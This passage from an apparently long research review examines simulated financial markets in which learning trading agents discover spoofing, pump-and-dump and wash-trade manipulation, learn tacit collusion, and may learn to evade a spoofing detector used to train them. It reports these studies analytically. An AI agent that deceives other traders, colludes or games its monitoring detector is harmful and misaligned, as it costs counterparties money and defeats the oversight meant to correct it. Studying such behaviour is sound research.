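rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(1 − 10x)

With k at 1, both shares stay constant if 25 per cent of traders read the book and 10 per cent manipulate. If they start anywhere else, they circle around that point. This is one such cycle:

| Manipulators | Book readers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | Most orders are honest, so more traders read the book |
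| 10% | 57% | Manipulation is very profitable and spreads, so readers start to lose money |
| 26% | 25% | Readers keep leaving, and manipulation stops paying |
| 10% | 5% | Manipulators keep leaving, and reading starts to pay again |

The cycle then returns to its first row. Averaged over time, the shares are still 10 and 25 per cent.

Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 doubles the share of book readers to 50 per cent but leaves the share of manipulators at 10 per cent. The higher penalty drives some manipulators away at first. The order book then becomes more reliable, more traders read it, and the extra victims make manipulation profitable again. This continues until reading the book is no longer profitable, which happens when 10 per cent of traders manipulate, whatever the penalty. The market still benefits because more traders use the information in the book. Only a penalty above 4, the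 most that a manipulator can earn, removes manipulation. With no penalty, manipulators drive out the book readers, the only traders they can mislead.

This result depends on an assumption that is probably wrong: that reading the book is just as valuable when everyone does it as when few do. If many traders act on the same information, each should gain less from it. Suppose that the reader's advantage is 1 − 10x − y instead. The cycles then die away, and penalties reduce manipulation:

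| Expected penalty | Book readers | Manipulators, original model | Manipulators, if readers compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Above 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both versions assume that traders must either trust the book or ignore it. A trader who learned to recognise suspicious orders could keep most of the benefit of reading the book and avoid most of the harm. Both versions also assume that each strategy's share adjusts smoothly. If traders in the original model changed strategy only at intervals, each swing would be larger than the last.

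Blume and Easley are sceptical of models like this. They think economists often use the replicator equation out of habit, although it describes imitation only under unlikely assumptions about what traders can observe. It suits reinvested capital, as in the betting example, better than firms trying to copy a rival's hidden methods. Scholl and colleagues found that simple predator-prey equations poorly approximated even their own simulated market, and they consider it an open question whether financial markets have such cycles.

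### How quickly selection works

A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Scholl and colleagues give a formula for how long it takes to tell a better strategy from a lucky one:

years needed = (number of standard errors ÷ difference in Sharpe ratio)²

At two standard errors, a difference of 0.5 takes 16 years to detect, and a difference of 5 takes about two months. Scholl and colleagues give the example of a strategy that beats the S&P 500 by 0.1, which would take 400 years to detect. These figures assume that returns are independent and normally distributed and that the market doesn't change. Farmer notes that real returns take longer to judge.

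Reinvestment can shift wealth between strategies without anyone judging them. But when Scholl and colleagues varied the reinvestment rate, f, from 0.1 to 3, the market approached its long-run state at about the same speed. The amount of noise in returns affected that speed much more.

Fast trading shortens these times because frequent trades let a firm tell a small average profit from luck sooner. If a program completed 100 of Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated round trips a day, each independent of the others, its Sharpe ratio would be about 12 at the lower volatility they tested, and a firm could tell its profits from luck in a week and a half. At the higher volatility, the ratio would be about 1.4 and the firm would need about two years. Honest high-speed trading has the same advantage, so selection is likely to work much faster on all kinds of rapid trading than on long-term investment.

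A firm that tests many programs will also find some that were merely lucky. In Farmer's example, 20 random strategies are tested on four years of data. If they are all worthless, there is about a 37 per cent chance that at least one shows a profit of two standard errors or more.

Short trials also leave out rare losses. Suppose manipulation leads to a heavy fine once every ten years on average. A two-month trial would miss the fine 98% of the time, so the firm would usually choose among its programs as if k were zero. Outside investors tend to wait longer. Farmer cites a rule of thumb that a fund needs a five-year record to attract serious money, which gives a fine more time to occur.

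### When traders can stop reading the book

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) tested whether traders would keep reading an order book that contained false orders. Their simulated market has one asset and 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each arriving trader gets a rough estimate of the asset's value and places an order for one unit, using one of 11 strategies. In seven of these, traders ignore the order book and bid a random amount below what they think the asset is worth, or ask a random amount above it. In the other four, traders use recent orders, both filled and unfilled, to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade, and choose the price with the highest expected gain.

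Wang and Wellman looked for equilibria, in which no trader could do better by switching to another of the 11 strategies. Their search doesn't show how a population would reach an equilibrium, but under the replicator equation a population already at one would stay there. They repeated the search for nine combinations of how much the asset's value fluctuated and how rough the traders' estimates were, and ran each mix of strategies 20,000 times.

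Without a spoofer, some traders read the book in 16 of the 18 settings. The exceptions were two small markets in which the asset's value fluctuated a lot and traders already had fairly good estimates of it. Markets where traders could read the book generally had prices closer to the asset's value and larger total gains from trade.

The spoofer arrives a tenth of the way through the session and keeps a bid for 200 units just below the best bid. The buy side holds only about 12 units on average in markets with 28 traders and about 30 in markets with 65. Whenever the best bid changes, the spoofer instantly replaces its order, so the order never trades.

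Wang and Wellman first kept everyone else's strategy fixed. The false bid raised the price in every market that had book readers, and raised it more in the smaller ones. Where most traders read the book, the effect grew over much of the session, because each reader's higher bid seemed to confirm the others' beliefs. Traders who ignored the book gained some of the money that book readers lost, but total gains fell and prices strayed further from the asset's value.

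Wang and Wellman gave the spoofer a simple trading plan to buy below the asset's long-run average value, wait, then sell above it. They ran the plan with and without a false bid during the wait to measure what the bid was worth.

| Market | Average profit without spoofing | Average profit with spoofing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders | 201.8 | 206.1 | 2% |
| 65 traders | 46.3 | 50.5 | 9% |

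The plan already made money without deception, and spoofing added only about 4 in each case. An expected penalty of 5 per session would have made spoofing unprofitable on average.

When the other traders could change strategy, fewer of them read the order book, but some still did in most settings. The spoofer usually reduced total gains from trade, though in large markets with very rough estimates it could raise or lower them. Even with a spoofer, markets with book readers generally did better than markets without them. The book was therefore still worth reading for many traders, even though they knew that one participant was trying to mislead them.

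This supports half of the two-population model. Book readers became rarer when manipulation appeared, but enough remained to keep it profitable. However, the simulations always had exactly one spoofer, regardless of its profit, so they can't show whether manipulators would multiply or whether the sizes of the two groups would cycle.

With a fixed number of manipulators, the original version of the model predicts that either everyone reads the order book or nobody does. Wang and Wellman's simulations often produced a mixture, both with and without a spoofer, which suggests that the version in which reading becomes less valuable as more traders do it is more realistic. If so, penalties should reduce manipulation as well as encourage reading.

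Better ways of reading the order book might also help. In early tests, Wang and Wellman found that the book-reading strategy could be harder to spoof if it weighted orders by how recent they were. They did not include this version among the 11 strategies, so traders who distrusted the book could only ignore it.

### Liquidity

The gain of about 4 may understate what spoofing can earn, because Wang and Wellman's spoofer was crude. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues tested better spoofers in a similar market. The market has 12 traders who read the order book, 12 who ignore it, one spoofer and one market maker. They created nine levels of liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price, by varying how close the market maker's bids and offers were to the asset's estimated value and to one another.

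The spoofer always bids for 200 units just below the best bid and offers one unit for sale. Gu and colleagues compared three ways of pricing that unit. A baseline spoofer prices it one tick (the smallest price step) above the estimated value. A tuned spoofer uses whichever markup earned the most in earlier trials at that level of liquidity. The third spoofer uses reinforcement learning to adjust its markup to market conditions.

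All three spoofers made money at every level of liquidity, but the tuned and learning spoofers made much more than the baseline in illiquid markets. The best markup was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid. The spoofer made fewer sales in illiquid markets but earned more on each. Traders who ignored the order book gained from the spoofer's presence in every market. Traders who read the book generally lost money to the two better spoofers, especially in illiquid markets, but often gained from the baseline spoofer because it sold at such low prices.

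Gu and colleagues attribute the protective effect of liquidity to the market maker's offers to sell. When there are many offers near the asset's true value, book readers can see that a low bid has a good chance of trading, so the false demand affects them less. These offers also undercut the spoofer's own. Speed helps the spoofer most in liquid markets. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that updated its orders about every 50 steps earned 34.5 per cent more than one that updated them about every 167 steps, compared with 12.6 per cent more in the least liquid market.

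In the two-population model, lower liquidity would make it more profitable to mislead each book reader. If it doubled the manipulator's maximum gain from 4 to 8, with a penalty of 1 and competition among readers, the share of manipulators would rise only from 7.5 to 8.75 per cent, because the share of readers would halve to 12.5 per cent. The penalty needed to remove manipulation would also double.

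Gu and colleagues' traders can't respond in this way, because half of them read the order book in every market, however much they lose by it. This may explain why spoofing did so well in the least liquid markets. Williams and Skrzypacz, whose market maker allows for spoofing, by contrast expect the most spoofing at intermediate levels of liquidity. Gu and colleagues' reported profits also include whatever the spoofer's sales would have earned without a false bid, so they can't be compared directly with Wang and Wellman's gain of about 4. One of the spoofers was a learning program, but the researchers supplied the false bid and the program learned only what price to ask.

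## Do learning agents discover manipulation when they are rewarded only for profit?

Gu and colleagues supplied part of the manipulation themselves, as did the designers of some other experiments with a single learning agent, who put it into the reward or the list of actions. In other experiments the designers supplied only ordinary orders, and in a few the agent could do little except buy and sell. The less the designers supplied, the better the evidence that the agent discovered manipulation itself.

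### Manipulation supplied in advance

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies and called one type the manipulator. Every agent can sell, hold or buy in steps of half a full position, and is rewarded for returns adjusted for volatility. The manipulator also gets a bonus each time it changes its position, and gives less weight to later rewards. Aldridge and colleagues use the bonus as a stand-in for wash trading and front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order). But the agents trade at recorded prices that don't react to them, so the manipulator can't mislead anyone. It had fewer spells of heavy losses than the other agents, though its spells lasted longest. These results show how an agent behaves when it is rewarded for trading often, but they don't show whether an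 agent rewarded only for profit would manipulate.

An older experiment built manipulation into the trader's actions instead. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled a trader who wants to own more of two futures contracts in a rising market. The trader moves around a small grid, where a step up means buying one contract and a step right means buying the other. One square is blocked because nobody is selling. An honest trader starting next to the blocked square needs four steps to reach the goal by going around it. A "manipulative buy" shifts the blockage elsewhere, so a spoofer needs only two. Most steps, honest or not, give a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.

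Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then calculated the best actions in every square, and in most squares these included spoofing. This was almost inevitable, since they had assumed that spoofing works. They also simulated profits over 92-day periods using the S&P 500 and Nasdaq indexes. Spoofing earned 7.68 per cent on average, honest trading 6.85 per cent, and buying and holding 5.83 per cent. Recorded index prices can't respond to a false order, so the extra profit must have come from the benefit the simulation assigned to manipulative actions.

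The findings on deterrence are more useful. When the researchers raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, to represent fines, spoofing was no longer the best action in any square. But when they instead made spoofing unreliable, with only a one-in-ten chance of shifting the blockage, it remained among the best actions in some squares, partly because a failed spoof cost no more than an honest order.

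### Ordinary orders in a harmful sequence

A designer can leave spoofing off the list of actions and still supply all its parts. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, studied a program that acts as a market maker. At each step it can post a small or large limit order on either side of the book, trade at once with a market order, or do nothing. Unfilled orders expire before the next step. The program's reward is

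change in wealth − α × (number of shares held)²

where α measures how much it dislikes holding shares, or owing them. None of these actions is manipulative by itself. Cartea and colleagues call it manipulation when a program that wants to sell posts a large bid and follows it with an offer.

The sequence can be profitable because traders react to the order book. The table shows how often orders at the best price in Apple shares were filled within five seconds on Nasdaq in April 2023. The book counts as buy-heavy when more than twice as many shares are waiting at the best bid as at the best offer, and sell-heavy when more than twice as many are waiting at the best offer as at the best bid.

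| State of the book | Offers filled | Bids filled |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 43.9% | 62.1% |
| Balanced | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Buy-heavy | 58.2% | 46.9% |

Suppose the program holds shares and the book is sell-heavy. If it offers a share now, the offer has a 44 per cent chance of selling. If it first posts a bid large enough to make the book buy-heavy, its offer at the next step has a 58 per cent chance. A market order would sell the share immediately, but at a worse price. The program sells without waiting if α is very high, and may buy more shares if α is very low. For some values in between, the best plan is to post the large bid first and then the offer.

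Cartea and colleagues prove that such values exist whenever offers fill more often than bids in a buy-heavy book and bids fill more often than offers in a sell-heavy one. Apple, Amazon and Intel shares met both conditions over five seconds, one second and half a second. The result covers any learning algorithm that eventually finds the best strategy, but does not show how long learning would take. If the spread shrinks to zero, the manipulation disappears, because a limit order no longer gets a better price than a market order.

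The proof assumes that a large bid always makes the book buy-heavy, but Cartea and colleagues show that it still holds if the bid only makes this more likely. That weaker assumption is easier to believe, given what Fabre and Challet found on Coinbase. The proof also makes a more doubtful assumption, that a large bid adds only one share to the program's holdings if someone fills it, as a small bid would. This removes much of the danger of posting a large false order.

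Some of the behaviour the proof covers is also close to ordinary market making. A program that doesn't much mind holding shares would prefer its large bid to be filled, since it could then sell at the offer and earn the spread. Cartea and colleagues call the behaviour spoofing only when the program would rather not have the bid filled. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), another version of the work, reports that the best strategies spoof more often as the market maker becomes more tolerant of inventory risk.

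### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd trained an agent in the simulated market described earlier, where 10 of about a thousand traders read the order book. The agent can buy a fixed number of shares at once, post a bid slightly below the market, refresh that bid, cancel it, sell everything it owns, or do nothing. Its inputs are the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it owns shares and whether selling now would meet its profit target. Its reward is the dollar profit when it sells, minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. The agent learned by Q-learning for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more. Byrd repeated this process ten times.

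| Agent | Average daily profit | Average daily result of a book reader | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | $517 | −$1,654 | 0.000 |
| Learner that can't post bids or cancel | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | $48,627 | −$158,853 | 0.842 |
| Learner with all the actions | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.755 |

The third column leaves out the fastest book reader, which did better than the others. The spoofing score is a detector's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely recent orders resemble a spoofer's.

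With every action available, the agent earned about 150 times as much as the restricted agent, mostly at the expense of traders that read the order book, and its orders looked like spoofing. Nobody had rewarded it for false bids or shown it an example. However, Byrd had first checked that a hand-written rule could spoof with the same actions. Byrd also chose the size of the bids, so the agent learned when to post, refresh and cancel a large bid but did not discover that large bids were worth making. It made $61,764 a day with bids for 2,500 shares, $120,997 with bids for 1,500 and only $23,644 with bids for 750.

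Byrd's averages imply that when the spoofer bid for 1,500 shares, the ten traders who read the order book together lost about $5 million a day. The spoofer received only 2.4 per cent of this, and the thousand traders who ignored the book received the rest. The spoofer also sometimes suffered catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when someone filled its false bids.

### Training an agent not to spoof

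The detector is a neural network that examines an agent's last 20 messages to the exchange. Its only inputs are whether each message places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or sell. Byrd trained it on simulated trading that included a hand-written spoofer. In a test on new examples, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others.

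Byrd then used the detector in two ways to discourage spoofing. One reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

new reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

The second method leaves the reward unchanged but makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would make its recent orders look like spoofing. The agent earned $19,987 a day with an average score of 0.072 under the first method, and $21,871 with a score of 0.043 under the second. The catastrophic losses also stopped. Byrd concludes that the agent remained profitable without learning to spoof.

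This is doubtful, because the book readers still lost about $85,000 a day each, nearly 50 times as much as they lost to the agent that couldn't spoof. The guided agent also still earned about 40 times as much as the honest ones. It may have found a way to mislead book readers that the detector hadn't been trained on, since an agent that learns under a detector's supervision has an incentive to find whatever the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises. The detector's near-perfect test results don't show that it would recognise a new method, because it was tested on the same hand-written spoofer that had supplied its training examples.

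### Profiting from a benchmark

An agent that has something to gain from the price itself can manipulate it without placing false orders. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a manipulator whose total profit depends partly on a published benchmark. The paper tests simple hand-written strategies and strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table of estimates.

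The manipulator earned less from its trades than before, but its gains from the benchmark more than made up the difference. Total trading profits in the market also fell. When Shearer and Rauterberg included gains from the benchmark, the market's traders were better off in total, at the expense of outsiders with opposite stakes in the benchmark. The designers gave the manipulator its stake, but such stakes are common in real markets, and an agent that has one could learn to manipulate the benchmark even if it is rewarded only for total profit.

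### Evolving a manipulator

In their 2026 experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed the order book. One large investor trades once a day in a market with 20,000 small traders. Seventy per cent of the small traders become more likely to buy when the price has risen over the past five days, and the rest trade at random. The price moves with the square root of net demand and drifts about 1 per cent of the way back towards its starting value each day.

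The investor starts with enough money to buy a quarter of the shares available for trading. Each day it chooses how much to buy and how much to sell. If it does both at once, the overlap counts as wash trading, which doesn't change the investor's holdings. Wash trading is therefore available from the start, and the market's rules guarantee that it pushes the price up.

A small neural network makes the investor's decisions. Zhou and colleagues trained it with an evolutionary method that tests 40 versions of the network, shifts its settings towards those that performed best, and repeats this for 800 generations. This is similar to how a firm might test several programs and keep the most profitable, but the method also creates new versions. The versions never trade against one another.

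The investor that emerged repeats a cycle of about 222 days. It buys for about 26 days, pushes the price up for the next 38, partly through wash trades, then sells over about 130 days and waits for 28. It returned an average of 37.7 per cent over 2,000 trading days, or about 4 per cent a year, and made money in all 20 test runs. Buying and holding lost 33.4 per cent in the same market, and simple rules based on recent price changes lost between 0.6 and 3.9 per cent.

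Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the market one at a time to see which ones the strategy needed, a procedure called ablation.

| Market | Average return | Cycles in 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| All rules in place | 36.7% | 9 |
| Wash trades don't move the price | 39.7% | 7.7 |
| No daily limit on price changes | 37.6% | 8.7 |
| Small traders follow trends as strongly when the investor sells | 37.1% | 8.8 |

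The test in the last row removes a rule that made small traders react less to price changes while the investor was selling. That rule could have helped the investor sell without starting a panic. None of the changes harmed the investor. However, Zhou and colleagues kept the trained network fixed in all these tests. These results show that the finished strategy doesn't depend on wash trades moving the price, but an investor that had never been able to wash trade might not have found it.

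The main text of Zhou and colleagues' paper gives the final return as the only reward, but the supplement mentions a bonus for completing cycles. When they retrained the network without the bonus, it still produced 6 to 11 cycles, with higher realised profits. The retrained network is therefore better evidence that a reward for profit alone is enough for an agent to discover manipulation.

It's less clear that the investor deceived anyone. To explain the cycles, Zhou and colleagues reduced the market to a pair of equations, in which the small traders' demand is about 1/140 of the investor's. Removing that demand only shrinks the price swings from 2.27 to 2.17 per cent. If the simulation works the same way, the investor makes most of its money by trading against the formula that sets the price, as in a round-trip manipulation, and hardly needs the small traders to follow it. The paper's claim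 that cycles require square-root impact also comes from the equations, and Zhou and colleagues don't report training an investor in a market with linear impact.

Doubling the length of the test also added little profit. The investor returned 39.0 per cent in a 2,000-day test and 43.2 per cent in a 4,000-day test.

### Learning a round trip from limited data

Tsaknaki and colleagues studied an agent that can act only by trading. In each of 21 periods it chooses how much to buy or sell, knowing only its holding, the time and the price, and it must finish with no holding. There are no other traders to follow it and no order book, so it can profit only by round-trip manipulation. Price impact is extremely concave. Doubling an order increases its permanent effect on the price by only 7 per cent, compared with 41 per cent under the square-root law.

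The experiment tested whether an agent that learns by trial and error could beat a conventional method. The agent practised on 500 simulated round trips, using a form of deep reinforcement learning that can choose trades of any size. The conventional method was given the correct form of the impact curve but had to estimate its parameters from 500 or 5,000 ordinary orders before calculating the best round trip. The table gives average profits over 1,000 new simulations, in units of 0.0001. For comparison, the last column shows the best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed, calculated from the true curve.

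| Volatility | Learning agent | Conventional, 500 orders | Conventional, 5,000 orders | True curve known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |

At low volatility, 5,000 orders were enough to estimate the curve well, and the conventional method beat the agent. At medium volatility, the agent did better, even though the conventional method had ten times as much data. At high volatility, the agent's average profit could easily have been luck. With only 500 orders, the conventional method lost money at every volatility level because its estimates were badly wrong.

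One fortunate training run could explain part of the agent's advantage at middle volatility, because Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated the conventional method with 100 fresh samples of data but don't report a similar average for the agent. At this volatility, the conventional method with 5,000 orders had an average profit significantly different from zero in only 5 of the 100 repetitions, about as many as chance would produce, yet they describe it as significantly profitable.

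What the agent learned was to buy for 20 periods and sell everything in the last. The rules already required it to finish with no holding, so it only had to learn to keep buying. The published formula for its reward, moreover, is not profit:

reward = price × amount bought − cost of trading

The reward formula counts the price of a purchase as a gain. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell for 20 periods and buy at the end, which is equally profitable in this market. The reward formula therefore determined the direction of the manipulation.

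The size of the trades is harder to explain. At ordinary prices, an agent that maximised this reward in each period would always buy the maximum of 15 units and lose about 28 on each round trip. The spread of the agent's actual profits implies that it bought only about 0.05 units a period. That is close to the most profitable amount for this pattern, about 0.07, but the published reward doesn't explain how the agent learned to trade so little. Until someone explains this, the experiment is weak evidence that an agent can discover manipulation from profit alone.

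The same calculation gives trades of about the same size at all three volatilities. The agent seems to have learned the strategy even at high volatility, but the volatility made it impossible to tell whether the strategy worked. A firm could run such a program and be unable to tell from its accounts that it was profiting from its own effect on the price.

Learning in a real market would also be expensive. One maximum-size order costs 0.0675 in this model, as much as 135 successful round trips would earn. An agent that starts by trading at random could lose far more than it would later recover, so a firm would probably train it in a simulator first. The agent would then learn whatever manipulations the simulator's price formula allows, including some that don't exist in the real market. If Tsaknaki and colleagues had used the square-root law as their price formula and kept their other settings,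 the best two-speed strategy would have earned about a nineteenth as much.

### Buying, selling and waiting

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) uses the agent with the fewest built-in components. The agent chose 800 times in a simulated session whether to buy one share, sell one share or wait. It did not have to sell what it had bought. Its only goal was profit, with any shares left at the end valued at a fixed fundamental price.

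Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to search for the most profitable list of 800 choices. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists, tried each one in the market and kept the 400 that earned the most. It replaced many of the others with combinations of the winners, made some random changes, and repeated the process. After 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated sessions, the best list was a pump-and-dump. The agent bought heavily early on, the price kept rising after it slowed its buying, and it then sold to trend-following traders.

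The learning agent had plenty of trend followers to sell to. Each of the other 900 traders formed an expectation from the share's fundamental value, its past price changes and random noise. Mizuta drew the weight on past price changes from a range a hundred times as wide as the range for the weight on fundamental value, so most of these traders were overwhelmingly trend followers.

Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that didn't respond to the agent, as in a test on historical data. This time the agent tended to buy because the price was below the asset's fundamental value, and no manipulation appeared. This supports the earlier argument that tests on recorded prices don't select for manipulation.

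One weakness of the experiment is that every session repeated the same market with the same random events, so the agent was in effect memorising when to trade in that one session. Its list of choices would be useless anywhere else. Mizuta also ran the search only once. As Mizuta argues, one success is enough to show that discovery is possible, but it doesn't show how often agents would discover manipulation in markets that nobody had chosen for the purpose.

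### What the simulated markets leave out

The victims in these experiments do not adapt to their losses. Byrd's traders who read the order book lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a day without changing strategy, and Mizuta's trend followers don't change theirs either. A real firm with such losses would change its program or stop trading. Spoofing might survive that response, since some of Wang and Wellman's traders kept reading the order book despite a spoofer, but it added little to the spoofer's profit. The large profits in Byrd's experiment are therefore a poor guide to what spoofing would earn once its victims had responded. Cartea and colleagues use real data on how often orders are filled, but the data come from Nasdaq in April 2023, and fill rates could change if false bids became common.

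The designers also chose how prices respond to trades, which matters most for the two 2026 experiments whose agents profit from concave impact. If Bonart is right that real impact adapts to each trader's pattern of orders, those profits may not exist outside the simulations. The case for learned spoofing is stronger, because spoofing only requires traders to react to displayed orders, and the data from Nasdaq and Coinbase suggest that they do.

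None of the agents that learned to manipulate for profit could be fined for it. Honest trading would have been the better choice for Byrd's most successful spoofer only if fines averaged about $120,000 per trading day, or less if the book readers defended themselves. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found that a high enough fine stops spoofing, but their trader pays it immediately. Real penalties can arrive years after the trading, while Byrd's agent learned to spoof in ten simulated days. A designer could add an expected fine to the reward during training, but would need a way to recognise manipulation and would face the same difficulty as Byrd's detector.

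Only one agent learns in each of these results. They show, most convincingly for spoofing, that an agent can discover manipulation when it has suitable orders to choose from and other traders trust the order book. They can't show whether manipulation would spread, because a second learner might imitate the first, trade against it or, as Cartea and colleagues point out, cancel its effect by posting a large order on the other side of the book.

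## Do competing learning agents end up colluding?

When several agents learn in the same market, each one's best strategy depends on what the others are learning. Economists studying this have mainly asked whether the agents learn, without communicating, to compete less aggressively so that they all earn more. This tacit collusion isn't deceptive in itself, but agents that can coordinate this way might also learn to push a price up together.

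### Pricing programs

This line of research began with sellers of ordinary goods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that sell similar products and set prices by Q-learning. Each firm's program receives the previous round's prices as input and is rewarded for its own profit. The programs can't send messages and have no instructions to cooperate.

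To measure the outcome, economists use a profit index:

profit index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as they would under a single owner. With two firms, it averaged about 0.85 in the main experiment.

High profits alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting a rival is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round after both had finished learning. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both gradually returned to the old high prices. The price war generally cost the first program more than it had gained from the cut, so the programs had learned something that worked like a threat. Adding rivals weakened the effect, and the index fell to 0.64 with three firms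 and 0.56 with four.

In that market, every firm sees exactly what its rivals charged, whereas traders on an exchange usually see only a price that combines everyone's orders. Some of the people they trade with also know more than they do.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied Q-learning market makers whose clients may have private information about an asset. A market maker who sells too cheaply attracts clients who know the asset is worth more. The algorithms learned to account for this risk, but they also charged more than the competitive price, and the markup shrank as more market makers joined. They kept no record of past prices, so the threat of punishment can't explain why they didn't undercut one another.

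### Speculators who know the value

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies programs that trade on private information. In each round of the simulation, a new asset appears, trades once and then pays out its value. The programs act as two speculators who know this value in advance. Noise traders place random orders. A large group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but can't tell them apart. It sets the price to balance avoiding a large inventory against keeping the price close to the asset's value.

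In the main version, the investors who ignore news sell 500 units for every rise of 1 in the price. They absorb most of what the speculators buy, so an order for 500 units raises the price by about 1. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average. Ignoring noise, the model's formulas then give these results:

| Speculators' orders | Price rise | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 (competition) | 0.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
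| Both buy 146 (halfway) | 0.58 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Both buy 125 (cartel) | 0.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| First buys 188, second buys 125 | 0.63 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

The speculators earn the most in total if each buys 125, but either one could then earn more by buying 188. If both buy 167, neither can earn more by changing only its own order.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that use the update rule given earlier, with α at 0.01 and γ at 0.95. A program's situation is the last round's price and value plus the current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries. At first the programs choose almost entirely at random, and the share of random choices takes about 14 million rounds to fall to half. A session ends only when neither program's preferred choices have changed for a million rounds. Dou and colleagues ran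 1,000 sessions for each setting.

### When the price works as an alarm

With very little noise, the profit index averaged about 0.75, and the speculators' profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. They would earn this much if they traded halfway between the competitive and cartel amounts.

The index is weak evidence by itself because the 15 order sizes ranged only from just below the cartel amount to just above the competitive one. In the example, a program could buy between 121 and 171 units. By the model's formulas, two programs that picked among these sizes at random would have an index of about 0.68.

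Other tests show that the programs had learned to collude. When Dou and colleagues stopped them from seeing the previous round's price, the index fell to zero. The programs could therefore learn to compete, and they needed to see that price to collude.

Dou and colleagues also changed the noise traders' order in a single round to move the price against the two speculator programs. A change equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order had no effect on later trading. Changes of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all made both programs trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the round after that. They did so even though neither had deviated. When Dou and colleagues instead forced one program to place a larger order, it earned more in that round, but both programs then traded aggressively and lost profit.

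Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Each agent trades gently until the price crosses a threshold, then trades aggressively as a punishment. Edward Green and Robert Porter described it in 1984 for firms that can't observe one another's output. To reproduce the programs' behaviour in a theoretical model, Dou and colleagues set the threshold about 2.8 standard deviations of noise from the expected price. Crossing it started a punishment about a third of the time, and the punishment lasted at most two rounds.

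This punishment is mild, but the gain from deviating is also small. In the example, a speculator who deviates when both are buying 146 gains at most about 2. Each round of competition costs it 5.2, so the expected punishment also costs about 2. The same punishment would be too weak to sustain a full cartel, where a deviation gains nearly 8. This fits the programs' tendency to stop about halfway.

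The programs learn the punishment without any concept of a threat. Early in training, when rivals trade at random, large orders earn more than small ones, so both programs learn to place them. As random choices become rarer, each program mostly trades against the other's large orders, and its estimate of what large orders earn falls. Occasional experiments then show that small orders earn more after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders keep price moves moderate, so the same situation recurs and confirms the estimate. After a large price move, the programs still estimate that large orders earn the most, so they place them, and this acts as the punishment.

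### Collusion through bad luck

Speculators can use the price to detect cheating only if it reveals how they traded. In the low-noise setting, a typical noise order moves the price by 0.0002. Dou and colleagues also tested noise a thousand times larger, where a typical order moves the price by 0.2, more than the difference between the competitive and cartel prices in the example. At that noise level, the price-trigger strategy disappeared, but profits remained well above the competitive level.

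Dou and colleagues attribute this to an asymmetry in how the programs learn. If a program places a large buy order while the noise traders are also buying, the price jumps, the program loses money, and it lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are. It then avoids them, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the noise traders happen to be selling instead, the program makes a windfall and its estimate becomes too high. But it then uses large orders often, and later results correct the mistake. The asymmetry affects large orders most because noise changes their profits more. At the higher noise level, one standard deviation of noise changes the profit on an order of 125 by 25 and on an order of 167 by 33.

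Both programs therefore trade too cautiously. This caution is a mistake for each program individually, but each benefits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and use "artificial intelligence" for collusion that relies on the price. When they forced one speculator to trade more heavily under high noise, it earned more and its rival did not respond. The speculator still went back to cautious trading afterward, because a single good round barely changes its estimates.

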